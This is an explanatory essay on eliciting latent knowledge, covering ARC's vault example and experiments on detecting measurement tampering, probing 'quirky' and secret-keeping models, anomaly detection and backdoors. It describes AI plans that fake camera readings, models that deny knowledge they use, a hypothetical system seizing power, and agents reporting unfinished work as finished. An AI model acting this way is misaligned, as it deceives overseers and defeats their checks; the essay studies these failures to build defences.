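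Training on approval could also cause the misjudgment. If a judge accepts "finished" whether or not the work is complete, the agent gets the same reward in both cases and has no incentive to learn to check. It may then sincerely report success when the work is incomplete.

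## Asking the predictor what it knows

No person in the vault example knows that the diamond is gone, so developers can't correct the owner's high rating of a false picture. But the predictor may contain this information, since it has to account for the tampering when it forecasts the picture. A model's *latent knowledge* is the facts that its internal computation represents but its output does not state. Christiano and colleagues want to add a component to the predictor, called the reporter, that would answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

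If the reporter answers "no", the owner can reject the plan, however good the predicted video looks. The planner could then search as widely as before but would gain nothing by fooling the camera. Astral Codex Ten compares the arrangement to a chess program with two outputs, one rewarded when White wins and the other when Black wins. Both outputs use the same knowledge of chess, just as a reporter would use the predictor's knowledge of the vault.

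The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. People watch the videos and label them with the right answers, which the reporter learns to match. Developers hope that it will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI runs the vault. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. But they describe a reporter that would pass the same training and still mislead the owner.

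### Two small Bayes nets

A *Bayes net* is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows. An arrow from one fact to another means the probability of the second depends on the first. Anyone who learns some of the facts can use the net to calculate probabilities for the others. Christiano and colleagues assume both the predictor and the person reason this way. Real neural networks are messier, but the researchers see no reason why an honest reporter should fail in such a simple case.

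Suppose the predictor's net looks like this:

plan → source of the camera's signal → later picture

plan → position of the diamond → later picture

The person doesn't understand the plan's several hundred commands, so her net is simpler:

is the diamond in the room? → later picture

is the picture genuine? → later picture

The planner's new plan would feed the camera a false picture while the robber takes the diamond. The predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, but it also calculates a 98% chance that the camera's signal will come from a recording and a 97% chance that the diamond will be outside the building.

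The *direct translator* is a reporter that converts facts in the predictor's net into facts in the person's net. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, it finds a 3% chance that the diamond's position lies within the walls and answers "no".

The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only what a person would see, which is the earlier video, the plan and the predicted video. It then works out what she would conclude. Suppose she believes that the diamond survives 90% of robberies, and that a false picture hides 5% of successful thefts. Her probability that the diamond is in the room is then:

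0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%

The human simulator therefore answers "yes". The table compares the two reporters in this case and in some easier ones.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber leaves without the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber leaves an empty pedestal in plain view | No | No | No |
| The robber holds up a photograph, with his fingers showing | No | No | No |
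| A hidden switch plays a recording during the theft | No | Yes | Unreliable |

If the training data contain only cases that people can label correctly, both reporters get every answer right. Training uses *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. Since neither reporter makes errors on these data, training might produce either one.

When every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well, but labelling mistakes make training favour the wrong one, the human simulator. Suppose that in 10 of 10,000 labelled videos, a convincing fake led the person to write "yes" when the answer was "no". The direct translator gives the true answer in those ten cases, and training counts those answers as errors. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

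Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this damage. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative. They could train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop cases where this makes the labeller unsure. They could also recheck the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in doubtful cases. The researchers think that enough care may bring the error rate down to one in a billion. They spend little time on the problem, though, because perfect labels would still leave the two reporters tied.

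### Labels from someone who knows more

Labels that are correct even for videos that fool the viewer could distinguish the reporters. A trusted person could produce such labels by operating the vault herself and trying to deceive other people, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the picture is genuine. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

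Training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, as a person could with enough time, and finds number 9. This reporter gives a wrong answer only when the operator's trick also fools the predictor, and then the direct translator gives a wrong answer too. Later, the vault's system may corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no person understands. Even the thorough observer would miss this, because none of the hundred weaknesses covers it.

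AI assistants could help people learn more about transistors. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work and that the assistants are honest. An operator could then use tricks that rely on what she has learned, and her labels would cover more cases.

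Christiano and colleagues object that people may need more computation to learn what the predictor knows than gradient descent needed to train it. For instance, a program that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. Under that limit, people may never learn some of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people would then miss any tampering that can be detected only with that missing knowledge.

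The next proposal, *imitative generalization*, uses machine learning to improve the person's net directly. It searches through possible changes to her beliefs. A model learns to imitate the predictions she would make after each change, and the search keeps the change that leads to the best predictions. She could then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the videos. Christiano and colleagues call this proposal even more speculative than debate and amplification. If it worked, people would get the best predictive net that the available computation could find.

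### A predictor with no concept of a diamond

The best predictive net might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Researchers call this an *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the predictor's concepts don't match human ones. Someone using such a net could predict the camera's picture very well and still not know how to use the net to tell where the diamond was.

Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and all other cells are dead at the next step. In the example, people living in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they have learned to recognise objects from how these totals change. One kind of object has five live cells and moves diagonally.

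The predictor tracks every cell but does not represent objects. The direct translator determines whether an object will be in a certain place by checking the predictor's forecast for the matching pattern of cells. The human simulator adds up the cells in each block and works out which objects a person would infer from the totals.

The translation here is easy to describe once someone knows the patterns, but other mismatches could be harder. For example, a predictor might forecast social change from the spread of ideas without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about networks whose internal steps don't resemble any concept a person would recognise. They point out that large language models already contain many computations that nobody can interpret.

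Translation may still be possible despite a mismatch. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us their program and a computer to run it on. Ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but people watching it run might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to familiar things. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. But the researchers want a way to recognise it in any predictor, and they don't have one yet. Without one, people with the best predictive net still don't know how to label the videos.

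### Making the human simulator cost more

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training might favour the direct translator for some other reason. Developers could minimise this total:

errors on labelled videos + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. When neither reporter makes errors, the one with the lower penalty wins.

One option is to penalise complexity. The direct translator needs something like a dictionary, whereas the human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons. If describing the simulator takes 50 million bits and the dictionary for a small predictor takes 10 million, the penalty favours the translator. But a larger predictor might need a dictionary of 80 million bits, while the simulator would stay at 50 million because its length depends only on the person. The penalty would then favour the simulator. In the Game of Life, for example,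 the rule "moves diagonally" is equally short for an object of any size, but the translator has to store the object's pattern cell by cell.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reconstruct a person's view of the whole scene to answer a single question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has done. But if the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes, even briefly checking many of them could take longer than simulating a person. The penalty would help if the training questions were much harder for the simulator than for the translator. A question about an encrypted message would not work, because it could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

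Developers could also penalise a reporter for using facts that the predictor computes late, such as the predicted video, which comes last and which an honest reporter shouldn't need. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator depends on a later step, when the predictor works out whether a person will see the rip.

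Unfortunately, another dishonest reporter could answer even sooner than the translator. It looks for evidence that the diamond will stay in the room or that the person will believe it does, and answers "yes" as soon as it finds any. If a skilled robber first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, this reporter can answer before the predictor has computed whether he steals the diamond.

Developers could also test whether a reporter is really reading this particular predictor. Astral Codex Ten compares this to checking on a Chinese translator by playing a recording in Klingon. An honest translator will say she doesn't understand, while one who has been making things up will "translate" it anyway. The human simulator needs only the video, so it gives plausible answers with almost any predictor. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors. However, a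 dishonest reporter could memorise what the right predictor looks like and produce nonsense for all the others. That takes little memory if the predictor follows a few simple rules, as it does in the Game of Life. But the same predictor may track so many cells that translation is long and slow, so combining this penalty with the earlier ones wouldn't necessarily help.

The last of these penalties is for inconsistent answers. Suppose a robber covers the camera clumsily in one case and skilfully in another, almost identical case. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the clumsy case is probably imitating a person. But training on such comparisons could produce a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to the people checking. The difficulty of doing this may depend mostly on the checks, so with a large enough predictor it could take less computation than translation.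 Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage.

### Questions with plain answers

Christiano and colleagues ask only for what they call *narrow* elicitation, which makes the task easier. The reporter has to answer questions the person already understands, in cases where anyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. It doesn't have to teach her new concepts or settle borderline cases.

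In one example, people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while an AI system represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the reporter could reasonably say that miasma was present, without having to explain viruses, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the same answer would be wrong.

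In another example, someone asks an AI system to make a strawberry from scratch. There may be no clear answer to whether the result counts as a strawberry, but people can ask whether it grew on a strawberry plant, which does have a clear answer. If they doubt that the plant was real, they can ask where it came from, and keep asking this about each earlier plant until they reach one that existed before the AI system did anything unusual.

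Christiano and colleagues propose a chain of daily judgments that relies only on plain facts, such as whether the person judging will be alive and fed the next day, so plain answers may be enough for safety.

They also describe how a reporter could fit into a larger plan. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very capable AI system is to reward it for baking delicious cakes, and that it eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. The researchers want the knowledge this system would have gained about the world, without training it to maximise cake ratings. A reporter would translate that knowledge into plain facts about whether people are safe. People could then use those facts to rate possible futures, and developers could train a different system on the ratings. Christiano and colleagues think building the reporter is much of the difficulty, but the other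 steps are also rough and unproven.

### Does the predictor really know?

The proposal assumes that the predictor represents the tampering, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of this. If 95% of the plans in the training data end with a picture of a diamond, a predictor that always forecasts that picture will be right 95% of the time without representing anything about the vault.

Pairs of plans provide better evidence. Suppose two plans differ only by one command, which makes the camera play a recording. Without it, the camera shows the robber taking the diamond. A predictor that reliably forecasts both pictures must compute something that distinguishes the plans. Christiano and colleagues use a similar test as one of their informal signs of knowledge. They look for a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with the fact in question and makes the predictions more accurate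 because of that correlation.

The predictor could pass this test and still lack information the owner wants. Once the camera is playing a recording, the picture no longer depends on the room, so the predictor can forecast an hour of video without determining whether the robber took the diamond. Training on video alone would not reward it for doing so. A perfect direct translator could then report the tampering but not the theft. So the owner would do better to ask whether the video shows what is happening in the room. Christiano and colleagues think a truthful answer to this question would be enough to avoid plans that tamper with the camera.

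The predictor might have no concept of tampering. It might have learned only that certain commands keep the picture steady, as a driver may know that turning a key starts a car without knowing anything about engines. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and judge each case individually. They argue that this is good enough for now, because every approach they have examined fails in cases where the model clearly knows better. This is a reasonable way to reject a training method, but it doesn't show that a real predictor will know about the tampering when the owner needs to ask.

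### Why demand a method for the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it would fail. A single coherent example, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method. They fear that a method which works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. They also say they can test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

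Astral Codex Ten warns that many of the resulting objections will seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and says the researchers admit this. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Training on easy questions might produce the direct translator in most real networks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this as one of optimists' two main hopes. The other is that developers can use weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise, to find a safer approach before stronger systems arrive.

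How much the worst case matters also depends on how soon people will lose the ability to check answers themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted in late 2025 from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that help from other models was sometimes useful only because the records were long. A method that usually works can be very valuable for models like these, because people can find its mistakes. The worst-case argument is much stronger for systems whose work nobody can check.

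The other strict requirement is that the predictor must remain as good as one trained without any safeguards. Developers could avoid an ontology mismatch by forcing a predictor to use human concepts. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was not looking for this kind of solution because the best predictor may be incomprehensible, so developers who accept the restriction could lose out to others who don't. The commenter thought the restriction might work in practice if the loss of accuracy were small and developers agreed not to build the riskier kind of predictor. Someone who thinks such an agreement is possible has less reason to insist on ARC's version of the problem.

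### What happened after 2021

When Christiano and colleagues published their report in December 2021, they hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution could work even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

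Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies to elicit latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, none larger than $20,000. With 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, the total came to $274,000. ARC later released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on another open problem that it described as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

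In 2025, a job advertisement from the Alignment Research Center, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, still referred applicants to the 2021 report for the organisation's high-level agenda. But according to its *Competing with sampling* (2025), the organisation's everyday work had the narrower goal of understanding a network's outputs better than the researchers could by running it on random inputs. They considered this goal more concrete and more directly useful than their earlier ones.

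Analyzing how a network works might reveal the risk of a rare failure before developers see an example. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake on one input in a million. If developers test it on 10,000 random inputs, they have only about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and set out its plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC aims to find *mechanistic explanations*, which account for a network's behaviour by analysing its computation. Researchers would use them to predict the network's behaviour in new situations, then train it to avoid any bad behaviour they predict.

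Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. ARC is also betting that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training it, but he thinks this is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and Christiano says that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of small test models, would be a huge milestone.

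The original difficulty would remain even if ARC found such explanations. Replying to a reader, Christiano says that people could use them to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. The estimate should rise sharply if a model began trying to take control, unless the model could do so without any investigation revealing it. The human simulator has the same weakness, because its answer also depends on what people would conclude from the evidence. Christiano writes that researchers will eventually have to find a way to refer to the causes of their observations rather than just the observations. ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle.

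The researchers clarified part of the difficulty with counterexamples that show exactly how several natural methods could fail. But ARC's plan in 2026 still depended on a technical breakthrough that its director thought unlikely.

### What is true and what people say

Language models have a simpler version of the same problem. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, someone asks a model what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The model was trained to continue text, and text about broken mirrors often mentions bad luck. If asked whether the answer was true, the same model might well call it a superstition.

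Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, and colleagues propose a different kind of predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would develop theories that explain its data, then use them to give probabilities for answers to questions. An important part of the approach is to represent "X is true" separately from "someone says X". The model can then treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming it is true.

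Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that broken mirrors bring bad luck. If people would repeat the saying equally often whether or not it was true, reading it a million times gives no evidence, so the probability stays at 1%. An ordinary language model that reads the same million sentences learns to continue them.

The separation also helps with labelling mistakes. When a convincing fake leads someone to label a video "yes", training treats that label as the right answer, which favours the human simulator. A truth-separating predictor could record only that the labeller *said* "yes", and explain this by the quality of the fake. If the diamond later turns up at a dealer's shop, the theory that it was stolen explains both the label and the sale, while a theory that covered only the labeller's beliefs would not explain the sale.

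This approach has the same problem when tampering leaves no trace in the data. The model may have a variable that its developers call "the diamond is in the room", but the variable could actually represent "a thorough investigator would conclude that the diamond is in the room". If the training data contain no theft that would fool a thorough investigator, both interpretations fit the data equally well. Removing the system's goals doesn't solve the problem either, because the human simulator only has to fit the data and doesn't need a desire to please anyone.

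Ontology mismatch could also return. If every variable is a readable sentence, the owner can at least ask about the diamond in words that the model uses. But the neural network that calculates the probabilities may represent facts that no sentence expresses, and people would then need a reporter for that network too. If developers prevented this by limiting the network to human concepts, it might predict less accurately, which ARC wanted to avoid.

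## Detecting faked measurements in experiments

The vault's owner can't check a reporter's answers because nobody knows where the diamond is. Researchers have therefore built small versions of the problem in which they know the truth but withhold it from the method they are testing. Some of these experiments test whether a detector can recognise *measurement tampering*, which means making measurements indicate success without achieving the outcome they were meant to measure. Others test whether researchers can extract a fact that a language model uses but does not state.

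### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into thousands of short computer programs. In each program, the vault is a list that starts with only a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then run a few commands that may add, remove or replace items.

At the end, the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed description of the contents. The measurements are all positive if the shine and hardness match a diamond's and the description includes the word "Diamond". The true outcome is whether the vault still contains a diamond.

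| Protector | Robber | Measurements | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Removes the last item | All negative | Nothing |
| Adds shiny glass after the diamond | Removes the last item | All positive | The diamond |
| Puts a hard rock before the diamond and fixes the shine reading and the description | Removes the last item | All positive | The rock |

Roger and colleagues call the program with the glass a *real positive* and the one with the rock a *fake positive*. A detector gives each program a score, which should be higher for real positives than for fake ones. The researchers measure its success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

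The detection method gets 5,000 *trusted* programs, built from simple commands that never produce a fake positive, and 20,000 *untrusted* programs that also use harder commands. All three measurements are positive in 10,000 of the untrusted programs, and 2,000 of these are fakes, but the method gets no labels showing which. This setup imitates a situation in which people understood an AI system's actions when they were simple but can no longer follow what it does.

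A language model first learns to predict the measurements, as the predictor does in the vault example. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector. Training it on the trusted programs alone doesn't determine whether it learns to judge "there is a diamond in the vault" or "all three measurements will be positive", because both are correct for every trusted program. In the same way, the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the easy questions.

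### Clues from tampering that failed

One method looks for signs of failed tampering. If the protector in the rock program had forgotten the description, the description would have listed a rock while the other two measurements still passed. This disagreement suggests that something interfered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to tell untrusted programs with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They then used it to look for the same signs in programs whose measurements were all positive.

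The more reliably the tampering works, the fewer of these clues exist. If a plan has an independent 90% chance of faking each of three measurements, at least one fake will fail 27% of the time. If the chance is 99.9% for each, at least one will fail only 0.3% of the time, so a detector has far fewer examples to learn from.

Roger and colleagues tried several other methods:

- A probe learned to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones. They hoped it would react more strongly to fakes, because fakes might be stranger than honest successes.
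- They removed from the model's activity the signal that best showed whether all the measurements would be positive, then trained a probe on the trusted examples. With that signal gone, the probe might have to rely on the diamond.
- They left out part of the untrusted data when training the model to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, so that it would be less likely to count successful tampering as success.

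They tested the methods on three more datasets. For one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit, sometimes by fair means and sometimes by planning to deceive an auditor. GPT-4 also provided the labels for what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the ground truth in this dataset is a language model's judgment. Another applies a list of editing rules to a text, and the detector must tell whether the last rule took effect or other rules produced similar changes.

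The last dataset contains functions and their tests. One function should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes both its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem that developers will soon face, although the model sees the tests in advance, which is unrealistic.

They trained detectors on the true labels to estimate an upper limit on performance. The table also shows the original model's AUROC for predicting single measurements.

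| Dataset | Predicting single measurements | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Profit stories | 0.92 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | 0.84 | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function tests | 0.77 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The probe for failed tampering did best on the stories and the edited texts. On the stories, some simpler training methods did worse than guessing because they tended to score fakes above real successes. Roger and colleagues describe the diamond result inconsistently, writing in one passage that no method came close to the ceiling and in others that four did.

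Detection was best where the model predicted the measurements best. This makes sense because a model that can't predict a test result may not represent what would cause it. But four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and these differ in other ways. In particular, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the edited texts or the function tests. The researchers could not tell whether their methods failed on those datasets for reasons that would also apply to real tampering.

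### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that answer correctly when the question contains the name "Alice" and make a particular mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so the model labels 23 + 45 = 68 as true for Alice and 23 + 45 = 78 as true for Bob.

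The researchers made 12 sets of questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, geography and product reviews, and trained 96 of these "quirky" models. They then trained probes to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set. The main test used Bob's questions from the hardest quarter.

A probe can succeed on Alice's questions by finding either what the model represents as true or the answer the model is about to output. Bob's questions separate the two because the model's answers to Bob are often false.

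Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor came from a probe trained to reproduce the wrong answers given to Bob, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. Averaged over the tasks, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87:

share of the gap recovered = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

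The paper gives 75%, calculated before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

The models did contain the knowledge behind the missing quarter. A probe trained on correct answers to Bob's questions scored 0.862, almost as high as the 0.867 of a probe trained on Alice's. The knowledge was hard to find using only labels for easy questions.

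A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the results also depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. This rule is useful because it doesn't require any answers to Bob's questions.

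The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. Two other methods needed almost no labels. One of them searched for an internal signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation, so in principle it could learn from questions that people can't answer. But it recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including the hard ones.

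### Did the diamond appear for the usual reason?

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano suggested a less direct approach than using a probe to read off the right answer. Developers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is actually in the vault, and find an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that picture in those cases. When a new plan also leads to a picture of a diamond, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

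Normally a picture of a diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video, the picture still doesn't change, but now it's because he designed the copy to look identical. The usual explanation would fail even if the copy matched the diamond atom for atom. Christiano argues that if the diamond still appears for the usual reason, it seems reasonable to say that nobody has stolen it.

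*Mechanistic anomaly detection* should flag a plan only when the predictor handles it in an unusual way, whether or not the plan itself looks unusual.

One of Christiano's test problems uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. Two sensors are 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically. In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single five-cell object has travelled between them. The object moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it covers the distance in 200 steps. In the test, two separate objects happen to hit the sensors with the same delay. The readings match those in training, and a detector has to distinguish the two causes.

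One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that people may also want a system to succeed in unusual ways. For example, an honest plan might lift the diamond into a hidden safe during the robbery and put it back afterwards. The diamond would then appear in the final picture for an unusual reason, so a strict detector might reject the plan.

A more basic obstacle was that, in 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought that finding explanations in a large network might be impossible. ARC's later search for mechanistic explanations continues this work.

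### Statistical stand-ins for an explanation

Experimenters have so far mostly used a simpler substitute for an explanation. They record a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flag new examples where the activity is statistically unusual. Mallen and colleagues tested this on their quirky models by recording the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measuring how far the outputs for each new question fell from the normal range. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's questions.

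An AUROC of 0.95 is less reassuring when tampering is rare. Suppose the scores of honest and tampering plans follow normal distributions with equal spread. A threshold that catches 90% of the tampering will then also flag about 15% of the honest plans. If 10 plans in 10,000 involve tampering, the owner gets 9 correct warnings and about 1,480 false ones. The warnings could still help her choose which plans to investigate, but she couldn't treat each one as proof of tampering.

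The test may also have been too easy. Every normal question contained the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for wrong ones. The detectors learned from four of the names that called for correct answers, and the test used only new names. In their comparison, this made detection worse on nearly every task, often much worse.

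They tried many kinds of detector on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC on some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Size of a city's population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Tone of a review | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the detectors' poor scores on Llama came from tasks where the model had not properly learned to answer the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. This doesn't explain the results on reviews, where the behaviour did differ and the average detector still did no better than chance. The population task was also flawed because the right answer was "yes" for all the trusted questions and "no" for all the normal test questions.

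Most detectors based on internal activity succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations between them as high as 0.99, so combining them is unlikely to make up for their individual failures. Another kind of detector estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer. Its results were less closely related to the others, but a simple combination of the two kinds did no better than one alone. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may help when mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests.

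*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports much stronger results on a different task. The models it tested contained *backdoors*, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Its detector doesn't rely on patterns of internal activity, and it achieved near-perfect AUROC on simple triggers, complex triggers and a model built to defeat activity-based detectors. The last result is encouraging because older detectors were weakest against that kind of model. But a backdoor deliberately gives a model two separate ways of producing its output. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean first test for that reason, and warned that they are much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a faked picture of one.

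### Secrets that a model uses but denies

In 2025, several groups moved on to models that withhold a particular fact. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of these models. The first gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but won't reveal it. The third answers questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing when asked. The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For instance, a model with the secret word "gold" chose that word when it was free to give hints about any word.

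The researchers then used a smaller language model as an auditor to guess the secret. They told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it extra evidence from one of several techniques. Some techniques used only the audited model's text. In the most effective of these, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply, or of the user's next message, and let the audited model continue. Others used its internal activity, for example by converting the activity at a middle layer into the words it most strongly favoured.

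When the auditor questioned the models directly, the text-completion techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Reading the models' internal activity helped less, but still more than having only the question and answer. Almost no technique worked well on the secret word, although the completion techniques did better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

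Cywiński and colleagues explain that looking inside the models was less effective when a model could refuse a direct question without using its secret, because the secret may not be active then. On ordinary questions, where the models did have to use what they knew, internal evidence considerably raised the auditor's success in most cases. The vault's predictor should be more like a model answering ordinary questions, since it has to account for tampering to predict the picture.

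An earlier draft of the study made the internal techniques look better than they were. The researchers had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret, and this narrow training affected all of the models' internal activity. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the techniques became far less effective on the secret-word model. The group's *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a proof of concept from a few months before, had found that both kinds of technique could recover a secret word.

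### Models that describe another model's activity

Each probe answers only one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question put in words about another model's internal activity, which makes these oracles more like the reporter than probes are. A language model's activity at each word is a long list of numbers. The researchers insert these numbers into the oracle's computation at marked places in a prompt, then ask a question such as "Is this statement true?"

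Each oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions that the other model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and many required the oracle to guess the words just before or after the ones that produced the activity. None of the activity came from models with secrets.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on secret-keeping models like those of Cywiński's group. An oracle identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier technique that looked inside the model. It named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4%. It needed only a single question, while the earlier techniques needed separate tuning for each task. The oracles also equalled or beat the best text-only technique on two of the three kinds of secret.

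In a further test, an oracle was given the difference between a model's activity before and after extra training, and was used to identify what the model had learned. For example, it could detect that a model had learned to give risky financial advice, even when the prompt was unrelated to money. It performed about as well as an existing method that needed careful tuning.

The oracles' fluent answers create a problem that a probe's single number does not. An oracle learns from questions whose answers people or programs could supply, so it could turn out to be a human simulator, which guesses what a sensible person would say about the text that probably produced the activity. The secret-word test is useful because the word never appears in the text, so such a guess would usually fail. The test is weaker evidence about how an oracle would handle a faked camera picture, because the guess there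 would be "the diamond is safe", which would sound reasonable.

Researchers are still changing how they train these models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the conversations and the word-guessing task, two of the three parts of the standard training material. It proposes using better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activity from several layers at once. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, on the theory that a model can interpret its own internal states better than an outsider can. The persona has direct access to those states, but its answers come from the network whose honesty is in question.

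### Tests in which someone knows the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers could compare the results with the truth, and they used it for more than the final score. Roger and colleagues used true labels to decide which methods to feature in their paper. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. These are ordinary research practices, but the vault's owner couldn't follow them. She would have to choose a method, a layer and a question without learning which choice was right. She also wouldn't get the hint that Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor about what sort of secret to look for.

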